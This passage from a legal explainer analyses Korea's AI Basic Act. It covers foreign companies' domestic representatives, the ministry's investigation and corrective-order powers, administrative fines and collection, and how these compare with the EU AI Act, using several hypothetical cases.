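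The company must notify the ministry of the appointment in an official letter that gives the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address, and must publish the same details on a website. A company may appoint more than one representative but must give the details of all of them. A company that only signs a contract with a law firm in Seoul has not complied.

If the representative changes, 이 advises that the company must correct the notification without delay, but the legal basis for this may be weak. ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026), a news report from August, says that a bill introduced in May by the lawmaker Cho In-cheol and others would require companies to report a change. That provision would hardly be necessary if the Act already clearly required this. The bill would also require companies to name a contact person and maintain a permanent line of communication.

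### Who answers for the representative's mistakes

Under Article 36(3), if the representative breaks the Act while carrying out its tasks, the law treats the violation as the foreign company's own. The company therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it gave the representative the right documents and the representative lost them.

Suppose a developer of high-performance AI finishes a safety report on time and sends it to its representative in Seoul, but the representative submits an old version by mistake. The developer has then failed to submit its results properly, and the ministry can treat the mistake as the developer's own. The developer might be able to recover its losses from the representative under their contract, but that would be a private matter between them.

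Article 36(3) covers only violations connected with the representative's tasks, so a client would not be responsible if the law firm representing it broke the Act while running its own AI service. The article also does not make the representative responsible for the developer's violations, such as a failure to carry out any safety measures. Cooley's statement that the representative is "legally responsible" could suggest otherwise.

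The practical effect is probably small for companies that provide neither high-performance nor high-impact AI. Asking for confirmation of high-impact status is optional, so a company does not break the Act if its representative doesn't ask. The company would still be at fault if it skipped its own Article 33 review.

### Companies with a Korean subsidiary

Article 36 covers only operators with "no address or business office in Korea". Many large foreign AI companies have a Korean subsidiary, and they could reach different conclusions about this condition depending on which English-language briefing they read. Lee refers to companies without a local address, and Cooley to companies without a physical office in Korea. The International Trade Administration says the rule is particularly relevant to companies that serve Korea from abroad "without a local entity". A company might infer that it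 no longer needs a representative once it sets up a subsidiary in Seoul.

The ministry takes the opposite view. An official told ZDNet Korea in August 2026 that who operates the service matters more than whether the company has a Korean subsidiary. The official said a foreign headquarters that operates the service needs to appoint a representative even if it has a subsidiary in Korea, and added that the system is meant to connect foreign headquarters with the government.

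The wording supports the ministry in the most common case. A subsidiary is a separate legal person from its parent. If a company in California provides a chatbot to Koreans and its subsidiary in Seoul only sells advertising, the Californian company is the AI business operator. The Seoul address belongs to the subsidiary, so the operator has no address in Korea.

Korea's privacy law also suggests that having a Korean subsidiary does not remove a foreign company's duty to appoint a representative. Like the AI Basic Act, the privacy law's Article 31-2, which Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents* gives in English, applies to companies with "no address or place of business" in Korea. Since October 2025, the privacy law has required a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to choose that subsidiary as its representative, which would make no sense if such companies were exempt. The AI Basic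 Act has no such requirement, so a company with a subsidiary may choose a law firm instead, but Cho's bill would amend the Act to give priority to Korean subsidiaries.

The ministry's view fits the wording less well in other situations, such as when a foreign company has a Korean branch. Unlike a subsidiary, a branch is part of the foreign company, so its office is the company's own. A Japanese company that runs its AI service from Tokyo but has a branch in Busan therefore has a business office in Korea and, on the wording of Article 36, does not need a representative. The ministry might still want one if what matters is who operates the service and where, because the people who understand the AI are in Tokyo. But the official spoke about Korean subsidiaries, not branches, and the text gives the Japanese company the better argument.

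The ministry's view can also be too narrow. If the Californian company's Korean subsidiary runs the chatbot, signs the contracts with users, sets the terms and can switch the service off, the subsidiary is the deployer. It has a Korean address, so it needs no representative. But the parent still develops the model and provides it to the subsidiary, which makes the parent an AI developer with no address in Korea. If the parent meets one of the four tests, Article 36 appears to require it to appoint a representative, whereas the official's emphasis on who operates the service suggests that the subsidiary's presence would be enough. The difference could matter if the model is high-performance AI, because the parent has the duty to submit safety results.

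Many arrangements will not fit neatly into either of these cases. A Korean subsidiary may bill customers and answer their questions while the parent runs the model and decides what the service can do. The contract with users might name a third company in the group, in Ireland or Singapore. The official did not explain which of these facts decides who operates the service. Control over the service seems the best guide, because the ministry needs to reach the company that can supply the safety documents or fix a fault. A sales office often cannot do either.

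An official's remark to a reporter does not bind a court, and the phrase "who operates the service" is not in Article 36. More precise rules may follow, because the National Information Society Agency, a public body that supports the government's digital policy, has commissioned a study of the criteria for appointing a representative, the scope of its work and possible changes to the decree and notices. A foreign parent that runs its own service in Korea has little reason to rely on its subsidiary's address as an exemption, since it can appoint the subsidiary as its representative. Doing so costs little and satisfies both the article's wording and the ministry's interpretation.

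### The EU's authorised representative

The EU's AI Act also requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative. The duty applies to non-EU providers of high-risk AI systems or of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Friedl (2025) calls such representatives a cornerstone of EU digital and product safety law, and they also appear in EU rules on data protection, online platforms and medical devices. The table compares Articles 22 and 54 of the EU's AI Act with the Korean rules.

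| | Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Revenue, Korean users or an earlier fine | The kind of AI, whatever the provider's size |
| Main tasks | Submits safety results, requests confirmation of high-impact status, supports high-impact safeguards | Checks that the required documents exist, keeps them for ten years, gives them to authorities on request |
| Contact with authorities | Covers the three tasks | Authorities may address the representative on all compliance matters, in addition to the provider or in its place |
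| If the company breaks the law | No stated duty to resign | Must end its mandate and inform the authorities |

Under these triggers, some companies need a representative in Korea or the EU but not both. A Toronto start-up with $1 million in revenue that sells hiring software is too small to need one in Korea, unless it has already been fined for defying an order. It would need one in the EU because its software is high-risk. A large foreign image service built on another company's model would normally need a representative in Korea but not in the EU, because it provides neither a high-risk system nor a general-purpose model.

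The EU exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from appointing a representative unless the model poses "systemic risk", but Article 36 of the Korean Act has no similar exemption. If a Chinese technology group with revenue of 50 trillion won publishes a model's weights and the Korean Act applies to it, the group meets the total revenue test even if it earns nothing from the model.

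The EU representative also has more independence from its client. It must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaching its duties, and tell the authorities why. EU countries can fine the representative of a high-risk provider for failing in its own duties. A Korean representative supports the company and checks its documents, but Article 36 does not require it to report a client that ignores its advice.

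Yoon Hye-seon's *국내대리인 지정제도에 관한 연구* (2025), a law journal article comparing the EU's representative rules with Korea's, finds that Korean representatives often exist mainly on paper, respond poorly to consumers and have unclear legal responsibility. Yoon credits the EU with giving representatives real powers and clearer responsibilities, and with adapting the rules to each sector. Article 36(3) addresses part of this criticism by making clear that the foreign company is responsible when its representative breaks the Act. But it gives the representative no power over the company, so a Seoul law firm acting as representative cannot make headquarters send it a safety report.

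## Investigations and corrective orders

Under Article 40, the ministry may open a fact-finding investigation into an AI business operator and, if it finds a violation, order the operator to stop or correct it. For several of the Act's duties, including labelling, the ministry can fine an operator only after it has defied such an order.

The investigation clause was a late addition to the bill. The business newspaper Asia Economy (The Asia Business Daily) reports in *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* that the ministry added it on 21 November 2024, the day a subcommittee of the Assembly's science committee approved the bill. Officials told lawmakers they needed the power to deal with problems such as deepfake crimes. Lawmakers accepted it with little discussion in a five-hour meeting that also covered other contested bills. An aide to one committee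 member complained that the state could now investigate companies "whenever it wants".

The officials' explanation covers only part of the article. A person who makes a criminal deepfake with someone else's tool is a user, so the ministry can investigate the company that runs the tool but not the person who misused it. The power also applies to companies whose hiring or medical software has nothing to do with deepfakes.

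### What can start an investigation

According to Shin & Kim, the minister may open an investigation when the ministry discovers or suspects a violation, when someone reports one, or when someone files a complaint. An official who tries an image generator and downloads a picture with no label therefore has grounds to start an investigation without an outside report or complaint.

Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, from April 2025, describes the power more narrowly. It reports that the government can investigate only after it receives a report, and that it could investigate a company for not revealing the source of its training data. Shin & Kim's account is more reliable on both points because it lists the statutory article's triggers and duties one by one. The Act has no general duty to reveal where training data came from, although operators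 of high-impact AI must be able to explain in outline what data they used.

Shin & Kim mention no restriction on who may report or complain. A job applicant rejected by an AI system could presumably complain that the system lacked human oversight, even though most of the Act's duties protect users and applicants are affected persons, not users. A competitor or former employee could complain too.

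An investigation can concern three groups of duties:

- transparency under Article 31, which Shin & Kim describe here as marking and disclosing AI output;
- safety of high-performance AI under Article 32, including the duty to submit results to the ministry;
- the measures for high-impact AI under Article 34.

This list omits the duty to review in advance whether an AI system is high-impact (Article 33), but the omission has little practical effect. If a company skips the review and its system turns out to be high-impact, the ministry can investigate it for not taking the measures required by Article 34. The list also omits failure to appoint a domestic representative, but the ministry hardly needs an investigation to establish that, since companies must report the appointment to the ministry.

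### What officials may demand and inspect

Article 40 lets the ministry demand data from the operator and inspect its premises, as ITIF explains. Officials may enter the company's offices and examine its ledgers and documents. The records that operators of high-impact AI must keep for five years are an obvious thing to request. A labelling case may need no documents, because anyone can see whether a picture has a visible mark.

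ITIF objects that the power has no clear limits. A company might have to hand over source code, customer lists or pricing data in a case about a missing label. ITIF asked the ministry to specify in the decree what data it may request, for which purposes and under what conditions, and to rule out requests for business data unrelated to compliance.

The Act gives companies some protection against leaks. Under Article 42, as ITIF summarises it, anyone who leaks confidential company information obtained through duties under the Act faces up to three years in prison or a criminal fine. Article 41 extends the criminal rules for public officials to outside committee members and to staff of bodies that do work for the ministry. Neither article limits how much information the ministry may collect.

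The ministry has little direct leverage over a company that refuses to cooperate. According to both Shin & Kim and ITIF, the Act allows fines for three violations: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a representative and failing to obey an order. Withholding documents or turning inspectors away is not one of them. The ministry can still issue an order if other evidence proves the violation, so refusing protects a company most when the evidence exists only on its own servers, which is more likely in a case about risk management than in one about labels.

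### Surveys under Article 38

Companies may also receive questions from the government under Article 38, which concerns statistics about the AI industry. English readers can easily confuse these questions with an investigation, because the Korea Legislation Research Institute's online translation uses "fact-finding surveys" in the title of Article 38 and "fact-finding investigations" in that of Article 40. The Korean terms are easier to tell apart. Article 38 uses *siltae josa*, a survey of actual conditions, while Article 40 uses *sasil josa*, an inquiry into facts.

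According to ITIF, the draft decree listed the subjects of the surveys, including the size of the industry, companies' revenues, the supply of and demand for workers, facilities, technology trends and investment. The ministry may have a public institution or an association carry out the surveys. A questionnaire from an industry association about headcount is therefore a survey, and receiving one does not mean that the ministry suspects wrongdoing. A ministry letter that names a duty and asks for proof of compliance is probably part of an Article 40 investigation.

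Survey answers could in theory reveal a violation. Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Investigations bars agencies from using information for purposes other than the one they collected it for, unless another law allows it. The Act defines investigations to include collecting information to make policy, so this restriction should also cover surveys.

### How the general law limits the ministry

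The same framework act sets the basic rules for Korean agencies that inspect companies or demand documents from them. It applies where a more specific law has no rule of its own. Neither ITIF nor Shin & Kim mention a separate notice period in Article 40, so the general one should apply. The main rules are these:

- The agency must keep the investigation to the minimum that its purpose requires.
- It must give written notice at least seven days before it starts. It may give notice orally at the start of the investigation if a warning would let the company destroy evidence.
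- Investigators must normally keep to the matters in the notice, and they must show identification when they visit.
- They must visit during business hours or in daylight, unless the company agrees otherwise or the visit would then fail in its purpose.
- The company may have a lawyer or other expert present, and may record the proceedings.
- The agency may not investigate the same company again over the same matter unless it has new evidence of a violation.
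- It must tell the company the result within seven days of settling it.

These rules answer part of ITIF's criticism. If the ministry gives notice of an investigation into missing labels, its officials cannot simply go on to investigate the company's pricing. But "minimum" is a general standard, and a company that thinks a request is too broad has to object during the investigation. A list of permitted documents in the decree, as ITIF proposed, would give the company a firmer basis for refusing.

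Seven days' notice also gives a company time to add a label to its service. The label would fix future output but would not erase the earlier violation, and officials can save examples before they write to the company. The notice period carries more risk for records of testing or human oversight, because a company could use it to write documents that should already have existed.

### When the ministry may decline to investigate

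The ministry's draft decree of November 2025 contained two grounds for not opening an investigation. One applied when the ministry already had enough evidence, and the other when someone had made a report or complaint for an improper purpose, which The Asia Business Daily describes as private gain or obstructing officials' work. The promulgated decree left out some provisions that the ministry had announced during drafting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026), so a company should check the final text before relying on either ground.

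ITIF reads the draft as allowing the ministry to decline to act on either ground, but not requiring it to. A company targeted by a spiteful complaint could therefore ask the ministry to drop the matter, but could not require it to.

A company that avoids an inspection on the first ground may still receive a corrective order, because if the ministry has enough evidence to skip an investigation, it probably has enough to conclude that the company broke the Act. Shin & Kim describe corrective orders as following an investigation, so a company might argue that the ministry cannot issue an order without investigating first. The ministry could avoid this argument by opening a short investigation and putting its existing evidence on file.

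The second ground depends on the complainant's motive, which is a poor guide to whether a complaint is true. A company might report a rival's video generator for producing unlabelled videos because it wants the rival's customers, and the complaint may well be true. The ministry could decline to act on that complaint but still use the information in it to investigate on its own suspicion. The ground is most useful against complaints that are both malicious and unsupported, such as a long series of identical reports with no evidence.

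In September 2025, the ministry said that the standards for sufficient evidence, and for who judges a complainant's purpose, come from the framework act on investigations and the law on civil petitions. This gives officials a procedure, but companies cannot tell from it how much evidence is enough or which facts show that a complainant acted for private gain.

### Corrective and suspension orders

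If the ministry finds a violation, it may issue an order under Article 40(3). Park and DLA Piper call these corrective or suspension orders, while Shin & Kim write of orders to "cease and desist". Shin & Kim's translation makes it clearer that a company must stop the violation, not necessarily the whole service. For example, the ministry might order the operator of an image generator without labels to add them by a certain date. If the operator cannot do that quickly, it may have to take the generator offline in Korea until it can, which would make the order a suspension in practice.

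The table combines Shin & Kim's account of Article 40 with the three finable violations.

| Duty | Can the ministry investigate under Article 40? | When can it impose a fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to users (Article 31) | Probably | As soon as it establishes the violation |
| Labels on AI output (Article 31) | Yes | After the company defies an order |
| Safety of high-performance AI (Article 32) | Yes | After the company defies an order |
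| Review of high-impact status (Article 33) | Apparently not | Never for the review alone |
| High-impact measures (Article 34) | Yes | After the company defies an order |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | No | Never |
| Domestic representative (Article 36) | Apparently not | As soon as it establishes the violation |

A company that forgets to tell users that its recipe chatbot is AI can be fined straight away, but a company whose tool produces realistic fake videos without labels gets a chance to correct the problem first, even if the videos have already misled thousands of people. This difference is hard to justify by the harm involved.

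The argument for requiring an order before a fine is stronger when the duty is vague. Companies disagree, for instance, about what counts as adequate human oversight, and an order tells the company what the ministry expects. If the company then does nothing, it cannot plausibly say it misunderstood the duty. This matters particularly for Article 32, whose details depend on the ministry's unfinished safety notice. In August 2026, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry not to adopt that notice until it had finished revising the Act and its rules.

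A company can challenge an order in the administrative courts, normally within 90 days of learning of it. It must comply in the meantime unless the court grants a stay. Such a case could lead to the first court ruling on questions the ministry has so far answered only in guidelines, such as whether a business that builds its own loan-screening system is an AI business operator.

### A deepfake tool run from abroad

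In a hypothetical case, a company in Singapore with no office in Korea sells an online tool that puts one person's face on another's body in a video. With 5,000 subscribers in Korea and AI revenue of 2 billion won, the company is too small to need a domestic representative. Its videos carry no visible label. After the grace period ends, a teacher in Daegu finds a convincing fake video of herself online and complains to the ministry.

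The Act applies because the tool has users in Korea. The teacher does not use the tool, but her complaint can still start an investigation into the missing labels. She would have to go to the police about the person who made the video.

The ministry may be able to gather enough evidence of a labelling violation by using a company's service, but it needs the company's records to determine the extent of the violation. Suppose an official buys a subscription, makes three deepfake videos and saves them. None has a visible label, although the company must label deepfakes in a way that people can perceive. The ministry still does not know how long the company has left its videos unlabelled, how many it has made for Korean users or whether it offers a separate version with labels.

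The ministry has to give written notice, which is difficult because the company has no Korean office and its website lists only an email address. Under Korea's Administrative Procedures Act, an agency can generally serve documents electronically only if the recipient agrees. If the agency cannot find an address or deliver the documents, it can publish a notice on the internet and in an outlet such as the official gazette, which normally takes effect after 14 days. The investigation can then go ahead on paper even if the company has never read the notice.

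Korean officials could visit a company in Busan and examine its files, but Article 40 gives them no authority to enter an office in Singapore. They could inspect that office only with the company's consent or the Singaporean government's help. They also could not fine the company for ignoring the request for records.

The ministry can still decide the case because the three saved videos prove the main point. It tells the company what it intends to order and gives the company a chance to respond, as the Administrative Procedures Act generally requires. It then orders the company to put a visible label on its videos or stop supplying unlabelled ones to users in Korea. The ministry may again have to publish the order because it cannot deliver it.

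If the company complies with the order, the case ends without a fine. Otherwise, the ministry can fine it. The fine would also trigger the fourth test for a domestic representative, so the company would have to name a contact in Korea only after the ministry had completed the whole procedure without one. A larger company would have needed a representative from the start, which would have made the first letter much easier to deliver, even though receiving orders is not one of the representative's listed tasks.

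A complaint that interview software rejected applicants without human oversight would be harder for the ministry to investigate. Officials could not confirm it just by subscribing to the software. They would need the company's internal records and perhaps interviews with its staff, and without an office to visit, the case might never lead to a corrective order.

### The start-ups' objection

Korean start-ups objected to Article 40 mainly because of the investigation itself. At a ministry meeting that Asia Economy reported on 22 April 2025, one founder or manager said that a malicious complaint would force staff to stop their normal work to respond, since a start-up, unlike a large corporation, has no legal team to do it. The speaker said this process alone "could destroy a startup in an instant".

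The low fines make this objection stronger. An investigation could easily cost a small company more in legal fees and lost working time than the maximum fine of 30 million won, even if the ministry cleared it. Foreign companies without a Korean office face less disruption because officials cannot visit them, but they may have to pay for Korean lawyers and translation.

Another start-up representative described how a complaint could arise without malice. A start-up edits video with AI for a film producer and labels the result, but the producer removes the label. A viewer might then complain about the start-up in good faith. The start-up would have to prove that it had added a label, and the Act does not penalise the producer, who is a user.

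The ministry told the meeting that the decree might allow exceptions. Participants replied that exceptions without criteria would leave officials free to interpret them as they liked. Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* reports that the Korean AI Law Society had already set up a committee of 65 experts in February 2025, whose tasks included studying how to rationalise investigations and sanctions. The committee published a proposal in December, but Park, who chaired one of its subcommittees, says that its members found it hard to agree and that the result remained vague.

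The ministry announced the two exceptions on 17 September 2025. At that stage it planned to suspend only fines during the grace period and still investigate and issue orders, which would not have addressed the start-ups' main complaint. ITIF published its criticism of the investigation power later that month, and in October the BSA asked the ministry to clarify how the power would work.

In the National Assembly on 29 October, Hwang Jeong-a, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, cited ITIF's analysis and asked for a grace period of about three years for start-ups, covering investigations as well as fines. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, acknowledged that start-ups felt significant pressure from the prospect of investigations and said the ministry was considering a grace period for them, according to Asia Economy's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. Shin & Kim report that the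 ministry later extended the grace period to investigations and corrective orders.

The two exceptions in the draft decree addressed only a small part of the objection. They might spare a start-up from an obviously malicious complaint, but they would not help the video editor, because the viewer is sincere and the ministry has no evidence yet. The draft also gave small companies no shorter procedure and did not require a complainant to supply evidence before the ministry could act. The grace period gives start-ups much more relief, but it is temporary.

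But a permanent exemption from investigations would in practice leave start-ups free to ignore their duties to add labels or introduce human oversight, since the ministry normally has to investigate before it can order a company to comply. The National Human Rights Commission had already objected in 2025 to postponing enforcement of the Act. Requiring officials to check a complaint against publicly available output first, and to contact the company only if they find a likely violation, would protect the video editor better than testing the complainant's motive. This would work well for labels but less well for hiring software, where outsiders can rarely see the violation.

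## Fines: which violations, how much, and whether they deter

Article 43 of the Act lets the ministry impose an administrative fine of up to 30 million won for any of three violations:

1. failing to tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI, as Article 31(1) requires;
2. failing to appoint a domestic representative under Article 36(1);
3. defying an order to stop or correct a violation under Article 40(3).

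The ceiling does not rise with a company's size. A start-up and a company with revenue of 100 trillion won face the same maximum.

The list of finable violations is complete, because Korea's general law on administrative fines, the Act on the Regulation of Violations of Public Order, forbids agencies to fine anyone for conduct that no statute makes finable. A company that skips its Article 33 review therefore breaks a duty that has no penalty of its own. The Korean government's guide to drafting legislation calls duties without penalties "hortatory provisions" and advises drafters to consider whether they need some other sanction.

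### Missing labels and refused inspections

Some English-language summaries give a longer list of violations. The news site PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that failing to label generative AI could bring a penalty of up to 30 million won. Cooley lists refusing a government inspection alongside defying a corrective order. Article 43 does not directly cover failing to label or refusing an inspection.

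The confusion over labels probably arises because Article 31 requires both advance notice and labels, while Article 43 penalises only a breach of Article 31's first paragraph, which covers notice. Shin & Kim's table of sanctions likewise lists a fine for missing notice and a corrective order for missing labels. The figure that PYMNTS reports is right only for a company that has already ignored an order.

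If an image generator has neither a notice nor labels, the ministry can therefore impose a fine for the missing notice and issue an order over the missing labels.

The Act sets no fine for refusing an inspection under Article 40. However, the general law on fines separately lets agencies inspect a company's premises when they reasonably suspect a violation that carries an administrative fine, and it sets a fine of up to 5 million won for refusing or obstructing that inspection. The ministry could use this power if it suspected missing notice or a defied order, but not in a first case about labels or human oversight, because those breaches carry no fine until the company defies an order. The power is also of little use against a company with no premises in Korea.

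### Administrative fines, criminal fines and surcharges

English translations use "fine" for several Korean penalties that work differently. Kang Mun-Soo's *A Study on the Reasonable Monetary Disciplinary Measures under the Korean Administrative Law* (2009), written for the Korea Legislation Research Institute, explains the three that agencies use. The table adds the criminal fine and shows which of the four the AI Basic Act contains.

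| Penalty | Purpose | In the AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative fine (*gwataeryo*) | Penalises fairly minor breaches of administrative duties | Article 43, up to 30 million won |
| Criminal fine (*beolgeum*) | Punishes a crime after conviction | Article 42 only |
| Surcharge (*gwajinggeum*) | Takes away what a company gained by breaking the law | None |
| Compliance charge (*ihaeng gangjegeum*) | Puts repeated pressure on someone who has not complied | None |

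The only crime under the Act is leaking or misusing confidential information obtained through official duties (Article 42). An AI company that ignores the duties in Articles 31 to 36 commits no crime under the Act, so its managers do not risk prison for the violation.

The lack of a surcharge in the AI Basic Act matters more for large companies. Korea's privacy law normally allows surcharges of up to 3 per cent of total revenue, excluding revenue unrelated to the violation. For a company with 1 trillion won in relevant revenue, that is 30 billion won, a thousand times the maximum fine under Article 43 of the Act. In 2022, the privacy regulator imposed a surcharge of 69.2 billion won on Google, more than 2,300 times that maximum, for collecting behavioural data for advertising without proper consent.

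But 30 million won is high for a Korean administrative fine. Kang Mun-Soo counted 538 statutes with such fines in 2009, and only 29 had ceilings of 30 million won or more. The most common ceiling was 5 million won. Inflation has since reduced the value of these amounts, but the comparison suggests that the Act's fines are small mainly because lawmakers chose to use administrative fines. Kang also explains that surcharges exist because ordinary penalties can't stop a company that earns large profits from a violation.

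### The amounts in Annex 2

Annex 2 of the decree sets the amounts within the 30 million won ceiling. 이 reports that the fine for failing to appoint a representative is 20 million won for every violation, including the first. Fines often start low and rise with each repeat violation, so 이 warns foreign companies not to expect a lenient first fine. For the other two violations, Shin & Kim give only the 30 million won ceiling, so a company that has not checked the annex should use that figure to estimate its exposure.

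A flat fine is strict on a company that misses its first deadline by mistake, but it gives a company that has already paid one no stronger reason to comply.

The fine is small even for companies near the revenue thresholds for having to appoint a representative. The table compares the fine with the AI revenue threshold (10 billion won), the total revenue threshold (1 trillion won) and the revenue of a much larger company.

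| Annual revenue | 20 million won as a share | 30 million won as a share | Time needed to take in 20 million won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion won | 0.2% | 0.3% | About 17.5 hours |
| 1 trillion won | 0.002% | 0.003% | About 10.5 minutes |
| 100 trillion won | 0.00002% | 0.00003% | About 6 seconds |

These shares understate the effect on a small company because they are based on revenue, not profit. A start-up with revenue of 10 billion won and a profit margin of 2 per cent would lose a tenth of its annual profit.

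The general law also requires the ministry, like other agencies and the courts, to consider the motive for a violation, its consequences, and what the company did afterwards. Many decrees turn these factors into fixed percentages, often letting the agency lower a fine by up to half for a minor or corrected mistake and raise it by up to half for a serious one. Under such a rule, the flat 20 million won fine could range from 10 million to 30 million won, but could never exceed the statutory ceiling. A company that corrects its mistake early therefore has reason to send the ministry evidence of the correction.

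### Notice, objection and court review

The general law sets the same procedure for nearly all administrative fines in Korea. Before it took effect in 2008, as Kang Mun-Soo describes, procedures differed from statute to statute. The main steps are these:

- The ministry tells the company in advance what it plans to do and gives it at least ten days to respond.
- If the company pays within that period, the ministry may reduce the fine by up to 20 per cent. Payment ends the case.
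- Otherwise, the ministry considers the response and may impose the fine in writing.
- The company has 60 days from receiving the decision to object in writing. An objection cancels the effect of the fine.
- The ministry normally has 14 days to pass the case to a district court, which decides whether to impose a fine and how much.
- The company or the prosecutor can appeal against the court's decision.

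The Dutch company from the earlier example needs a representative because it earned 12 billion won from AI. Suppose it still has none after the grace period and the ministry plans to fine it 20 million won. With the full reduction for early payment, it would pay 16 million won. If it instead waits and receives the formal decision on 22 March, it has until 21 May to object. If it objects, it owes nothing until the court rules.

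This differs from the procedure for a corrective order, which a company normally has to obey while challenging it. A company that disputes both an order and the fine for defying it may have to go to two courts, the administrative court for the order and the district court for the fine. Challenging only the fine is risky, because the order would remain in force and the ministry could fine the company for continuing to defy it.

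The general law also provides two defences that are useful where the Act's duties are unclear. An agency cannot fine a company that acted without intent or negligence, or one that had a justifiable reason to believe its conduct was lawful. The Japanese company with a branch in Busan could use the second defence, since Article 36 exempts operators with a business office in Korea. A Californian company that relies on its Korean subsidiary's address for this exemption has a weaker case now that a ministry official has publicly rejected that reading. A company in doubt should ask the help desk in writing and keep the answer.

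The ministry has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. For a continuing violation, such as having no representative, the five years start only when the company appoints one or no longer needs one. Once a fine is final, the ministry has another five years to collect it, though steps such as seizing assets can restart that period.

### Fining a company again

The ministry can fine a company more than once, since Annex 2 sets amounts for second and third violations. It is less clear when one long violation, such as going three years without a representative, becomes a second one. The better reading is that a failure that continues after a fine counts as a new violation, at least once the company has had time to comply. Otherwise, a company could pay 20 million won once and never appoint anyone. But the failure is arguably one continuous violation, and the Act has no daily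 fine or set interval between fines.

Korean law has a tool for this problem, the compliance charge, which an agency can impose repeatedly until the violator complies, but the AI Basic Act does not use it. Kang Mun-Soo found the charge in 21 statutes in 2009, nine of which limited it to twice a year.

Orders give the ministry a clearer way to fine a company repeatedly. If a company ignores an order to label its videos, the ministry can fine it, issue a new order with a new deadline, and fine it again if it ignores that one. Even four maximum fines a year would total only 120 million won, or 0.012 per cent of revenue for a company that earns 1 trillion won.

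Fines for separate violations also add up. If a company has no representative and gives no advance notice on its chatbot, the ministry can fine it 20 million won for the missing representative and up to 30 million won for the missing notice. But if a single act breaks several rules, the general law allows only the largest fine.

### Collecting from a company with no assets in Korea

An unpaid fine grows by 3 per cent at first and then by 1.2 per cent of the original amount each month for up to 60 months. A fine of 20 million won can therefore reach 35 million won. The ministry can seize assets in Korea much as the tax authorities do, but it cannot seize assets held abroad, such as a bank account in California.

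Foreign courts are unlikely to help, since they generally refuse to collect another state's penalties unless a treaty or their own law provides for it. Even if one agreed, legal fees could easily exceed 20 million won.

The ministry would therefore look for the company's assets in Korea. If the Singaporean face-swapping tool's 5,000 Korean subscribers pay through a Korean payment firm, the ministry could seize the money that firm owes the company. It could also seize any Korean trademark or patent the company owns. If subscribers pay by card through a processor in Singapore, there may be nothing to seize.

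A Korean subsidiary's assets belong to the subsidiary, so the ministry could not simply take them to pay the parent's fine. It could, however, seize money the subsidiary owes the parent, such as a dividend or licence fees. It could not collect from a law firm serving as the domestic representative, because Article 36(3) makes the foreign company responsible for the representative's violations, not the reverse.

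The general law's one severe measure for persistent non-payment is detention of the company's head for up to 30 days. A court may order it if the company can pay but has left at least three fines, totaling at least 10 million won, unpaid for more than a year each. In practice, this threatens only executives who live in Korea or travel there.

A foreign company could also object that the general law covers violations committed in Korea, while its failure took place at headquarters abroad. The regulator could reply that users in Korea did not receive the notice, or that the company should have had a representative in Korea. Korean practice supports that reply. In 2023, the privacy regulator imposed an administrative fine of 3.6 million won on OpenAI for not reporting a data leak in time. Companies that want to keep doing business in Korea have good reason to pay such small fines, so the fines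 are mainly hard to collect from companies with little to lose there.

### The EU's fines

The EU's AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. Banned uses of AI carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent. Breaches of most other duties, including notice and labelling, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent. Giving authorities false or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent.

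For a large company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the EU ceiling for a missing label is at least 30 billion won. A small company with revenue of 10 billion won would face a ceiling of 300 million won, still ten times the Korean maximum. EU authorities must keep each fine proportionate, so actual fines may be much lower.

The EU also penalises conduct that the Korean Act does not. Authorities there can fine a company for missing labels without first ordering it to add them. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent for failing to supply requested documents.

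이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* for ZDNet Korea that the EU's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on the same day. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material also took effect on 2 December.

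The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. They will apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect earlier, in January 2026, but the EU's fines will be larger.

### Whether the fines deter large companies

Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for the IAPP on the September 2025 draft decree, dismisses the 30 million won ceiling as "a nominal sum" that does little to deter violations. Min is a privacy lawyer and expects serious oversight of AI to come from Korea's privacy law instead. Spelled out in full, the argument that the fines cannot deter large companies depends on four premises:

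1. A company breaks a rule if that costs less than following it.
2. The fines for a violation come to no more than a few tens of millions of won.
3. Following the rule costs a large company more than that.
4. Breaking the rule has no other serious cost.

The claim about motives is only partly true. Large companies employ lawyers to keep them within the law, and their business customers often require them to promise compliance. A bank in Seoul is unlikely to buy software from a supplier that openly ignores Korean law, however low the fine. The claim fits an anonymous company that sells face-swapping subscriptions much better, because it has no such customers.

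The claim about the size of the fines is sound. The ministry can impose them repeatedly, but even several a year would be a tiny expense for a large company. The ministry may also never find the violation, which lowers the expected cost further.

Whether compliance costs more than the fine depends on the duty. Adding a line of text to a login screen costs almost nothing, so even a small fine can be reason enough to do it. Suppose a law firm charges 10 million won a year to act as a company's representative. A company that expected a fine of 20 million won every year would save money by appointing the firm. If it expected only a one-in-four chance of that fine each year, the expected cost would be 5 million won, and the fine alone would not be reason enough to appoint the firm.

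For high-impact AI, the fine is far too small to deter violations. If testing, documentation and trained supervisors cost a company 500 million won a year, the maximum fine is 6 per cent of that. The ministry can impose it only after the company has defied an order, so a company that cared only about money would wait for the order before complying.

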